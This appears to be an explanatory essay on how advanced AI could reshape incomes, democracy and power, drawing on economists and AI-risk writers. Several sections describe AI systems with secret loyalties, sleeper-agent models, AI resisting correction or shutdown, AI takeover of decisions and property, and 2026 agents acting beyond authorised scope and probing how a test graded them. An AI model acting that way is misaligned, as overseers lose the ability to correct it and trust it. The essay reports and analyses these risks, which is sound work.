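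A universal payment that started at 20 per cent of average income would shrink to 2 per cent if its amount stayed fixed while average income rose tenfold. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to income from capital. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in firms or in a fund, grows with the economy automatically. The researchers warn that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because ownership would then become concentrated again.

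In his conversation with Patel, Imas prefers giving people property to sending them cheques, because people who live on government payments depend on whoever is in power. But shares bought today would do little for someone who lost a job in six months, and the fund might hold a leading AI company that fails while an unknown robotics firm takes its market. He expects governments to need several policies at once. A negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level, could protect them from the day it became law, while the fund grew.

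### What about countries that own little of the AI industry?

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers, and imported machines and methods made those workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end this catch-up, because cheap labour would no longer attract factories. Each country's relative income would then depend mainly on how much capital it started with.

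Oil, sunlight or minerals would help a few countries, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because energy is plentiful there. But natural resources provide such a small share of world income that poor countries could not live on them even if they owned them all, which they do not. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

When income goes to foreign owners, a country can become poorer while its measured inequality falls because, as Growiec and colleagues note, that income no longer counts towards domestic inequality.

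In the conversation with Patel, Trammell advises such countries to buy shares in the AI economy early, through a national fund or by helping citizens to invest. Suppose a country puts 2 per cent of today's national income into foreign shares every year and reinvests the returns. If the shares return 20 per cent a year, after 15 years the fund is worth about 1.4 times today's national income and earns 29 per cent of it each year. If they return 5 per cent, the fund earns about 2 per cent of today's national income each year. If other investors already expect a boom, the shares will cost more and the fund will earn less. Even 2 per cent a year is a lot to give up for a country where many people are poor now.

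Trammell would still spend something on education in case AGI takes a long time. Patel doubts that a country with poor schools could become good at retraining. Imas points out, however, that poor countries sometimes skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when it adopted mobile banking faster than Germany. Open models would make this easier by giving Nigerian firms nearly the same AI as American ones. Nigerian firms would still have to rent the chips to run it, and most of the rent would go abroad.

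Governments can also tax what AI companies sell in their country, wherever the data centres are. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which large firms contribute to a public fund in proportion to their domestic sales, so that moving capital abroad does not reduce the bill. Local customers would probably pay part of such a tax through higher prices, and a company could leave a small market to avoid it. A large country such as India would therefore have more bargaining power than Uganda, unless smaller countries set the tax together.

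## Would a few people or governments gain control over everyone else?

Public funds, payments to citizens and taxes on capital all depend on a government willing to maintain them. So far governments have had practical reasons to look after their populations, because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Firms also need people, as workers and customers. If machines did all this work, those reasons would disappear, and whoever controlled the machines would decide what income people received. Several writers therefore argue that power matters more than income, and that a country could become very rich while most of its people lost any say in how it was run.

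### What a strike would cost

Labour economics can measure part of this loss. Suppose all 100 workers go on strike in the earlier two-task economy with 96,000 units of compute.

| | Output before the strike | Owners' income before the strike | Owners' income during the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people can do care work | 980 | 490 | 0 |
| Machines can do care work too | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

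As long as only people can do care work, a strike stops production and the owners lose all their income. Once machines can do it too, a strike costs the owners nothing, because workers add only enough output to cover their own wages. The government could tax the owners and pay every worker ten times their wage. Workers would then be much better off than before, but they could not make the government continue the payments by striking.

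Firms would lose money while they replaced workers with machines, so strikes would still give workers some bargaining power for a time. People can also vote, sue and protest. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would keep those powers once nobody needed their work.

### How people could lose their leverage

Myerson divides workers into two groups, a division that became obvious during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because their work consists of receiving and sending information over the internet, and many of them guide decisions in large organisations. "Caretakers" had to be present to look after local matters. Nineteenth-century inventions favoured the networkers. Motors replaced muscle power, but people still had to process the information carried by electric communication, so twentieth-century companies and government departments needed a large,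 literate middle class. Myerson thinks this class may have helped democracy to spread. He expects AI to push people back towards local care work, leaving fewer people to direct larger organisations. Firms would also have an extra reason to invest in machines, since employees who gain new skills can demand higher pay.

This could happen well before AGI, because it requires neither robots nor AI that can do every job. But it requires AI that can coordinate an organisation as well as analyse information. The tests that Imas and colleagues collected suggest that AI agents often fail at working together, so a company might keep many managers after automating most of its analysts. The link between the middle class and democracy is also uncertain, because incomes, schooling and cities grew at the same time as the middle class and any of them could have helped democracy too.

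Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about governments. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in charge, by voting or by revolting. A government funded by income taxes gains from good schools and reliable courts, which make its taxpayers more productive. A government funded by oil can neglect both. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes from AI companies to be tempted to neglect them too, a problem they call the intelligence curse.

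The curse would threaten even jobs that machines cannot take. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of it in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. It would be a warning sign if taxes on AI companies reached a share similar to oil's in those countries.

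People could also lose power without anyone trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well mainly because they have depended on people to function. For example, people can reliably buy coffee, without anyone having to intend that result, because many others earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and buyers earn wages to pay for it. If AI did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and the economy would have less reason to produce what they want. Deliberate controls such as strikes and boycotts would also weaken.

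Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. A state funded by taxes on AI has little reason to represent its citizens, and AI gives it new ways to shape their beliefs, which makes it harder for them to organise. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

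Slow change, however, would give people time to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that stories of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Angry voters could interrupt that progress, as local opponents of American data centres have already done on a small scale. Kulveit and colleagues argue, though, that those who resist replacing people with AI will eventually lose out to those who do not. This is persuasive for firms in the same market, but less so for a large country, which can restrict what AI does within its borders and accept slower growth.

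### How many people does a coup need?

Even dictators need soldiers who obey orders and officials who come to work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace both, so that a very small group or even one person could take over a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots.

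A head of state might insist that military AI obey him or her personally. An army of robots would have no soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, and AI officials could keep the state running through a general strike. Company executives could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. If those systems built the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces could eventually buy a system that has it. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", test models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, find weaknesses in the constitution or hack into military robots.

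Replacing people with AI would also make a plot easier to hide. If each participant has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 100 people has a 13 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 90 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters choose people they trust and one participant's decision to inform can depend on the same things as another's. But a company that has replaced most of its engineers with AI has far fewer potential whistleblowers.

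A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post making the same argument, objects that the coup's leader would have to trust the AI to seize power and then hand that power over, with hardly any people left to control the AI. That risk might deter some plotters, but it would not protect the country from a reckless one.

### Do oil states show what would happen?

Political scientists have studied for decades whether oil money weakens democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews their work and finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960, and a statistical analysis combining 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy. There is much less evidence that oil turns existing democracies into dictatorships.

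In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the idea that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. They argued that oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their history. To allow for lasting differences between countries, they compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that resource wealth had this effect.

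Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries with oil income of at least $500 per person. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments gaining control of oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts, which gave rulers money to buy support without raising taxes.

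If the same holds for AI, it matters a great deal whether governments or private companies collect the profits. Private AI companies abroad resemble the old oil companies, whose profits did not noticeably hold back democracy in the countries where they drilled. A government that owned the AI industry, or depended on taxes from it, would resemble the oil states after 1980. The proposed national funds for holding AI shares could spread income widely, but they would also put the money under the control of whoever ran the government. A ruler would find it harder to withhold the income from shares that citizens owned directly, but might still confiscate the shares.

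Oil money has also led to very different results across countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 a head each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, because the ruler could use surveillance to detect a revolt early and drones to defeat it.

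Norway avoided the resource curse through good government. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, and had effective courts and little corruption decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* cites studies suggesting that resource-rich democracies tend to manage their wealth more prudently than less democratic resource-rich countries. However, a country whose AI revenue grew rapidly might not have time to build such institutions first.

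Ross reports no consensus on how oil protects autocrats, and most other minerals do not seem to have the same effect, so independence from taxpayers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The research on oil also gives rich democracies more reason for hope than Drago and Laine do. But oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, and they have a reason to develop other industries because their oil may run out. AI would have neither limit, so the history of oil could make the danger look smaller than it is for countries that automate their armies and civil services.

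### How a short lead could become decisive

Rapid self-improvement would leave competitors and governments less time to respond. When software improves faster, a lead of a few months means a much larger gap in efficiency, as with the lag between open and closed models.

Once a second developer has automated its research, it can follow the leader's path a few months later. The efficiency gap between them then keeps growing only if progress keeps accelerating. If improvements become harder to find and progress slows, the gap shrinks, though the leader may already have used its advantage.

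Davidson and colleagues illustrate how large such a gap could be with Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. About three years separated GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, from ChatGPT. The estimate is a judgement about research that nobody has yet automated, and it depends on the same uncertain feedback as other forecasts of acceleration. With a big enough lead, a developer could also buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training runs.

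The evidence up to April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published their report, was mixed on whether AI development was becoming more concentrated. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The cost of training the largest models was growing 2.5-fold each year, which would eventually exclude most competitors. But more than twenty organisations had trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained a model nearly as good as the best ones with relatively little compute.

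Developers who are behind can catch up as software improves, because matching a given model takes less computing power. At the recent rate of software progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in about two years. Thieves could match it sooner by copying the model.

However, this record may be a poor guide to competition between automated laboratories. Developers now catch up partly because researchers publish their methods or change jobs, and because anyone can study a model once it is on sale. An automated laboratory would have fewer researchers who could leave, and it could keep its best model private. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it four months later. If progress were nine times as fast, as in Davidson's estimate, a delay of that length would hide about three years of progress at the current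 pace. But if a shortage of chips for experiments limited the pace of research, a competitor with more chips might overtake a developer with better software.

Davidson and colleagues also fear that whoever seized power in the leading country could then dominate the rest of the world, through new weapons or much faster growth. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 20 per cent a year while the other grew by 3 per cent, the first would be about 21 times as large after 20 years. But even a much poorer country can deter an attack if it has nuclear weapons, so world domination would probably require a way to overcome nuclear deterrence as well as a larger economy.

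Courts and parliaments would struggle to keep up with such rapid change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. If that century of progress took four years, a two-year court case would span half a century's worth of it, and voters might get only one chance to replace the government in that time. They also warn that some decisions made during those years would be hard to reverse.

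### What could still limit their power?

Most pensioners will never work again, yet many rich democracies support them generously, partly because they vote. This shows that political rights can protect people who have little economic leverage. The comparison with workers replaced by AI is imperfect, because most voters expect to grow old themselves, and the officials who pay pensions and count votes are still human. Drago and Laine accept that institutions and culture can resist economic incentives for a long time, but think that incentives usually prevail in the end.

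Owners may also restrain each other. The richest 1 per cent of American households own more than half of the shares held by households, but there are over a million of these households and they have no obvious way to act together. Most also need courts to protect their property from a dictator as much as from a mob. Very unequal ownership therefore does not by itself give a few people political control. Shareholders would offer less protection if executives could run a company without their consent, or if the company had better weapons than the state.

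Superior intelligence does not automatically bring power either. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. *Extreme power concentration* uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, which can be hard to convert into one another. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. A company with superhuman AI would still need other people to obey it, unless it also controlled robots that could enforce its decisions.

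AI could also make citizens more powerful by helping them get cheap legal advice, check what officials say and organise campaigns. How much this helps depends on whether the powerful have much better AI. Drago and Laine describe a precedent from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford bronze weapons dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Open models help spread AI in the same way, but chips are scarce, as bronze was.

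Bremmer, in *Can democracy survive AI?*, takes some hope from the printing press, the railways and broadcasting, each of which upset politics before new norms and institutions restored a balance. He thinks closed AI models are now centralising power, and asks whether democracies can adapt in time. These limits on power would all work better over decades than over months. At least in strong democracies, they would probably prevent much of the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They offer little protection against someone who gains a decisive lead before the public knows about it.

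### What economists could measure

Employment and wages are poor measures of the power workers have because they can stop working. Suppose AI drafts all of a ministry's decisions and officials only approve them. The number of officials and their pay could stay the same for years, even though their resignation would now be a minor inconvenience rather than a crisis. Economists could estimate how much a ministry or firm would lose if its staff stopped work, and how long it would take to replace them. Unions and employers already make similar judgements when they negotiate.

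These estimates would show how much leverage people have as workers, but not whether they could use it or what would happen if they had none. Political science would have to address whether soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, whether a president would obey a court, and whether opponents of a government could trust each other. It would also have to address the choice between a national fund and shares that citizens own directly, because the two could pay the same income but give a ruler very different powers.

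### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test those systems for secret loyalties, and maintain security that holds even against their own executives. They also want developers to disclose how they use their compute and what their best models can do. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

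Using several suppliers of military AI protects a country only if the loyal parts of its force are able and willing to stop a disloyal part. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance, independent of the others, of selling a system with a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the entire force is disloyal is 10 per cent. With three, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one part is disloyal rises to 27 per cent. One disloyal part could be enough to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. If all three suppliers used the same AI to develop their systems, the chances would also not be independent, and the chance that the entire force is disloyal could be higher than 0.1 per cent.

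Safeguards against concentration of power can conflict with safeguards against misuse. Restricting an AI that can design weapons to one laboratory gives its leaders a dangerous advantage, but making it available to everyone gives terrorists access too. Davidson and colleagues recommend a middle course of giving several independent institutions access to the strongest systems. They would avoid a single national AI project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

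Drago and Laine propose first making the world more resistant to AI catastrophes, because the risk of catastrophe is one of the main arguments for putting AI under central control. They would then spread AI widely, starting with tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions. Competition could work against such tools, because a firm that can replace its staff cheaply has little reason to buy tools that keep them unless taxes or laws change the costs.

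Myerson suggests such a tax, with the revenue going to human education. He also wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions, and he thinks people could encourage higher safety standards in AI even without formal regulation. In his view, the countries that adopt AI first need to be the most careful.

A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these protections first. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but say that one person could not easily remove some of them, such as legislative oversight or limits that a supplier builds into the AI it sells. They also argue that even powerful people have good reason to support safeguards now, because none of them can be sure who would otherwise end up in control. That reason would no longer apply to anyone who gained a clear lead, so the safeguards would be easiest to agree on before anyone does.

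## What if the AI systems no longer served their owners?

A dictator with an army of robots depends on the robots to obey. The models of wages, taxes and ownership similarly assume that whoever owns an AI system decides what it does and keeps what it earns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks many economists make this assumption without noticing. In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he argues that ideas which work well for most of the economy mislead people about AGI.

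He uses "AGI" to mean chips, software and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company, running it for years and learning new skills along the way. He stresses that no such system exists yet.

### Is AGI capital or labour?

Economists call people's work labour and machines capital. Byrnes objects that each word carries expectations. His example of capital is an injection-moulding machine, which will never start a business or try to run the world. AGI would also be a machine, but in most other ways it would behave like a very capable worker. He thinks people who call it capital stop asking what it would want.

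A commenter, jmh, replied that economics already has the concept of human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge. That term describes AGI's potential abilities better than "machine" does. But a person's skills stay with the person, while a firm could copy an AI's skills and rent them out. Another commenter quoted the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI is partly extra labour, partly extra capital and partly higher productivity, and that none of the three describes it well.

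Byrnes's criticism is also less fair to the economists who study AGI directly. Restrepo, and Korinek and Suh, call machines capital or compute, but their models still allow machines to do all human work. The models leave out any goals the machines might have of their own.

### Would the price of AGI ever settle?

Byrnes also thinks economists are too quick to assume that a market will settle at a stable price. In an earlier post, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he argues that two familiar principles conflict when applied to AGI, which would be both a worker and a product. The first is that there is no fixed amount of work, so labour stays valuable as the number of workers grows. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, manufacturers expand production and get better at it, so the product gets cheaper. The first principle implies that the price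 of AGI should stay high, and the second that it should fall until people cannot compete. Byrnes guesses that an hour of AGI labour would cost well under ten cents.

He concludes that demand and supply would keep increasing each other. Whenever AGI was expensive, firms would profit from making more of it, and whenever it was cheap, AGI entrepreneurs would profit from finding new uses for it. He expects this to make the world economy grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. He cites humanity as a precedent, which grew from a few thousand people to eight billion in much the same way.

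One reply was that markets can clear every day while supply and demand both grow, and that economists have many models of steady growth. This corrects Byrnes's wording more than his conclusion. Another reply was that "high" and "low" need a unit of measurement. A wage could collapse when measured in computing power and still buy more manufactured goods, if the prices of those goods fell faster than the wage.

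The most important objection was that chips, electricity and the work of redesigning factories would limit the pace. Byrnes answers that firms would design around any shortage, and that brains prove a thinking machine needs no rare materials. He also points to cyanobacteria, microbes that can double in a day using sunlight and common chemicals. If a single one kept doubling daily, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in under five months, but light and nutrients run out first. The example shows that very fast copying is physically possible but that shortages soon limit it. We also can't infer from the existence of brains how long engineers would need to build a factory that copies itself.

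### Growth that people do not receive

Byrnes's third complaint is that a new technology can change the world while adding little to gross domestic product (GDP), if the technology is cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive. A commenter agreed that GDP misses free goods such as Wikipedia, but thought that AGI would have to transform many industries and that real GDP would reflect this.

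The opposite failure, in which GDP booms while people get nothing, matters more here. One commenter argued that the economy rests on people buying things for their own use, and that an AI has no such wants. Byrnes replied that spending on ambitious projects supports an economy just as well as spending on films. Jeff Bezos, for example, puts about $2 billion a year into rockets. An AI that wanted to build something could also earn and spend money, and economic statistics would record the activity even if no person wanted the result.

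### Trade or seizure?

His last point is the most serious. Comparative advantage explains why both sides gain from trade, but the stronger side could still gain more by killing the other and taking what it has.

Suppose people own land and power stations that are worth 100 a year to a group of AI systems, and charge the systems 60 a year to use them. The systems gain 40 a year by paying. Seizing the property would gain them 100 a year minus the cost of the conflict, so trade is better for them only if conflict would cost more than 60 a year. Courts, police and the threat of retaliation keep that cost high today. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, the cost would fall, and people could lose their property even though comparative advantage still held.

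Economists study theft, war and expropriation, so they have tools for analysing AI systems that stop serving their owners. Some of those who replied to Byrnes said that economists leave out AI coups because they don't expect AI to be able or inclined to carry them out, not because the word "capital" has confused them. One added that a growing number of economists now study AI that could transform the economy. Byrnes accepts that an economist may reasonably doubt that AGI is near. But he argues that someone who really expected superintelligence within fifty years would treat it as a central fact about the future, as people do with climate change in 2100, and he sees few academics doing so.

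He is right that the fourth point does not depend on dates, but it does depend on AI systems having aims that conflict with their owners' aims. The definition of AGI does not guarantee this.

### Physical action and information instead of capital and labour

Like Byrnes, Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, dislikes dividing the economy into capital and labour. In *Hardware and Software* (2024), Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka divide it into physical action and information processing. Hardware is everything that acts physically, including muscles, engines and computer chips. Software is everything that decides what the hardware should do, including human thought and computer programs.

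The framework treats hardware (physical work) and software (thinking) as complements, since neither produces anything alone. Within each category, though, machines can replace people. A hand-weaver supplied both hardware and software. The power loom took over the muscle work, but somebody still had to watch the threads and decide what to weave. Two centuries of better engines therefore increased the supply of hardware and made human thinking, the scarce input, more valuable.

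Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply this to AI that can do all cognitive work. The supply of software is then

A × (human thinking + digital thinking)

where A is the level of technology. Human thinking grows with the population. Digital thinking grows with the amount of compute and the efficiency of the programs, so it eventually makes up nearly all of the total. From then on hardware and software both multiply as people build more machines. Output grows about as fast as compute, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20 to 30 per cent a year.

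Restrepo reaches a similar result with compute and labour. Growiec's division has the advantage of showing decisions as an input. Choosing what a company builds, what a government funds or whom an army attacks is also information processing. Growiec and Prettner argue that people will become the bottleneck if they keep making these decisions. They conclude that a growth explosion would require an *AI takeover*, by which they mean that AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. This could happen without force, for example if firms hand over one decision after another because slower competitors lose customers.

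That conclusion is too strong if people can control the broad aims without approving every step, as shareholders do. If human decisions accounted for 5 per cent of costs, output could still rise twentyfold with people in charge before the boom ended, as in the earlier example of scarce land. Competition might still push firms and armies to hand those remaining decisions to AI.

### What would ownership no longer decide?

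In the two-task economy with 96,000 units of compute, output is 2,500 and the owners of the compute receive 2,400. Suppose the AI systems gain control of that income and spend 90 per cent of it on their own projects. Measured output is still 2,500, but the owners are left with 240, less than the 490 they received when only people could do care work.

A 30 per cent tax on what the owners receive would raise 72 instead of 720. The government could tax the AI systems directly only if it could still make them pay. A public fund that held shares in the compute on behalf of every citizen would lose as much as a billionaire with the same shares. Wages would become uncertain too, because the rule that a worker earns what it would cost to replace them assumes that employers keep their contracts and that workers can own a home and buy food.

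AI systems could come to have aims that differ from their owners' because developers train them rather than writing their goals line by line. A system may learn to pursue something that went along with good results in training but isn't what its developers wanted. Growiec and Prettner add that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so it need not be hostile or conscious to resist control. They describe five ways AI that had taken over could harm people.

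| What goes wrong | Example | When the harm comes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goal leaves people out | It puts all energy and materials into making paperclips | At once |
| The goal omits something people need | It counts most goods but not fresh water or breathable air | At once, or when technology makes the omission possible |
| The goal includes something deadly | It spreads bacteria that produce energy but kill people | When it discovers them |
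| Growth has side effects that the AI ignores | Pollution builds up, or people lose all sense of purpose | Gradually |
| The AI stops working | Nobody is left who can run its factories | When it stops |

In the fourth case, the AI may have started with good aims. People have often changed their minds about what is good for them, so they would need to be able to correct the AI later. But changing a system's goal usually makes that goal less likely to be achieved, which gives the system a reason to resist. AI safety researchers call a system that accepts correction *corrigible*.

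### The case that AI will remain a tool

Many economists and computer scientists think people will keep control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as normal technology, see it as a tool that people can and should continue to control.

The best argument for this view starts with the commercial reason developers have to make AI obedient. A company that buys an AI accountant wants correct accounts, and will not pay for one that moves money to its own projects. Users can also restrict what a system may access, record what it does and have other systems check it. Nobody has to give a single system control of the power grid, the factories and the army. If adoption takes decades, engineers can learn from small failures before large ones become possible, as they did with boilers and aircraft.

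There are also economic reasons to doubt the argument. A company that causes a disaster can lose no more than it is worth, and other people bear the rest of the loss, so it will spend too little on prevention. Customers can punish only failures they notice. Learning from small failures takes time, and rapid self-improvement would leave less of it.

Growiec and Prettner break the disagreement into four probabilities, which are that AI able to do all work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start and, if they are not, that it later resists correction. In their scheme the chance of catastrophe is

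arrival × takeover × [wrong goals + (1 − wrong goals) × resists correction]

If each of the four probabilities is one half, the probability of catastrophe is about 19 per cent. If the probability of takeover falls to one in a hundred and the other three stay the same, it is about 0.4 per cent. Someone who thinks AI will stay a tool can therefore expect AGI soon, doubt that anyone knows how to give it good goals, and still consider catastrophe very unlikely. Published guesses range from roughly zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). There is no record of similar events to check them against.

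Some evidence about present systems comes from 2026, when AI agents from more than one developer acted outside the scope people had authorised, including in attacks on other parties' computer systems. Developers responded by pausing some of their training.

These incidents show that an AI system can exceed the limits its owner sets. They also undermine the claim that commercial incentives have already solved this problem. But they don't show that superintelligence would try to take over. In the Hugging Face case, the agents seem to have been trying to understand how a test would grade them, which is very different from having a lasting plan to gain power. People also discovered what the systems were doing and could still stop them. It is unknown whether people could stop a far more capable system, or would agree to pause when a competitor was close behind.

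### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists can ask how much risk of catastrophe the benefits of AI would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year, but that each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

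He needs a value for life in the same units as consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in the risk of death implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. A 1 per cent chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, so continuing is worth the risk.

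As people get richer, they have more to lose and need the extra money less. In the model, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

| Each doubling of consumption adds | Stop when consumption has risen to | Years of using AI | Chance that everyone dies |
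|---|---|---|---|
| As much satisfaction as the last | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

In the middle row, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times consumption, where c is consumption relative to today. This multiple starts at six and reaches ten when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes 4.5 years at 10 per cent growth. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the cost starts at 12 per cent of consumption, and society should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases.

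Even infinite wealth changes little when satisfaction has an upper limit, as in the last two rows. In a second version of the model, AI brings a single risk of extinction on the day people adopt it. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much satisfaction as the last, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year, and only 7.1 per cent for unlimited consumption. Longer lives justify far more risk than extra consumption does. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk at 10 per cent growth would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because the lower death rate would offset the danger of extinction.

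The assumption about satisfaction may not hold. In an interview published by Epoch AI, Trammell says he expects inventors to keep creating new goods, and that these could make people less willing to give up consumption for safety as they grow richer.

Jones also assumes a single planner who weighs everyone's interests. In his model, extra consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich people, so poor people should accept more risk, and even a fully informed public would disagree about how much risk to accept. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company executives will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. Jones's model also leaves out the options of spending money to make AI safer and waiting until it is safer, though he mentions both as reasons to delay.

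### Waiting, and the weakest link

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the case for delay. According to Jones's summary, it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if some of the harms are irreversible.

Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 100, including 10 in the first year. Otherwise it causes an irreversible loss of 150. Adopting it now is worth 75 on average. If a year of testing would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is worth 81, because people give up only the first year's benefit and avoid the loss completely. If they could easily undo the damage, they should adopt at once and learn from experience. Waiting is also pointless if nobody uses the time to find out more.

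Weak links strengthen the case for caution about AI because they may bring its dangers sooner and its benefits later. Jones imagines somebody hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory with AI that is superhuman at programming. An AI system acting on its own could do the same damage.

If output depends on ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited amounts of one task raise output by only 11 per cent, while losing nine-tenths of one task cuts it by 47 per cent. AI that is very good at one thing can therefore do much more harm than good, long before it could replace most workers. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses, so the gap between potential harm and benefit is smaller where repairs are quick.

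### Likely, or important even if unlikely?

People who worry about losing control of AI often claim both that it is likely and that it would matter more than jobs and wages even if it were unlikely. The evidence for or against the first claim is weak. It consists of arguments about how training works, some misbehaviour by present systems, and guesses at the probability that range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent.

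The second claim is much easier to support. By Jones's figures, a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies is about as bad as a permanent cut of 6 per cent in everyone's consumption. If labour's share of income is 60 per cent, people would lose roughly that much if a tenth of all wages disappeared permanently and nobody else received the money. If the loss of wages lasted only ten years, or if the AI owners' gains could be used to compensate workers, the 1 per cent risk would be worse than the wage loss.

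But the "even if unlikely" argument fails when the probability is low enough. At a chance of 0.01 per cent, about the most that LeCun would allow, the equivalent cut is 0.06 per cent of consumption, and badly managed job losses could easily do more harm. Economists can consistently keep treating employment as the main problem if they put the risk that low, but not if they put it at 1 per cent, even though they would call catastrophe unlikely in either case.

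Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability justifies spending much more on AI safety than the world does now. They calculate how much it would be worth paying to remove the risk, but not how far any given research project would reduce it. To estimate that, economists would have to ask the people who build and test the systems.
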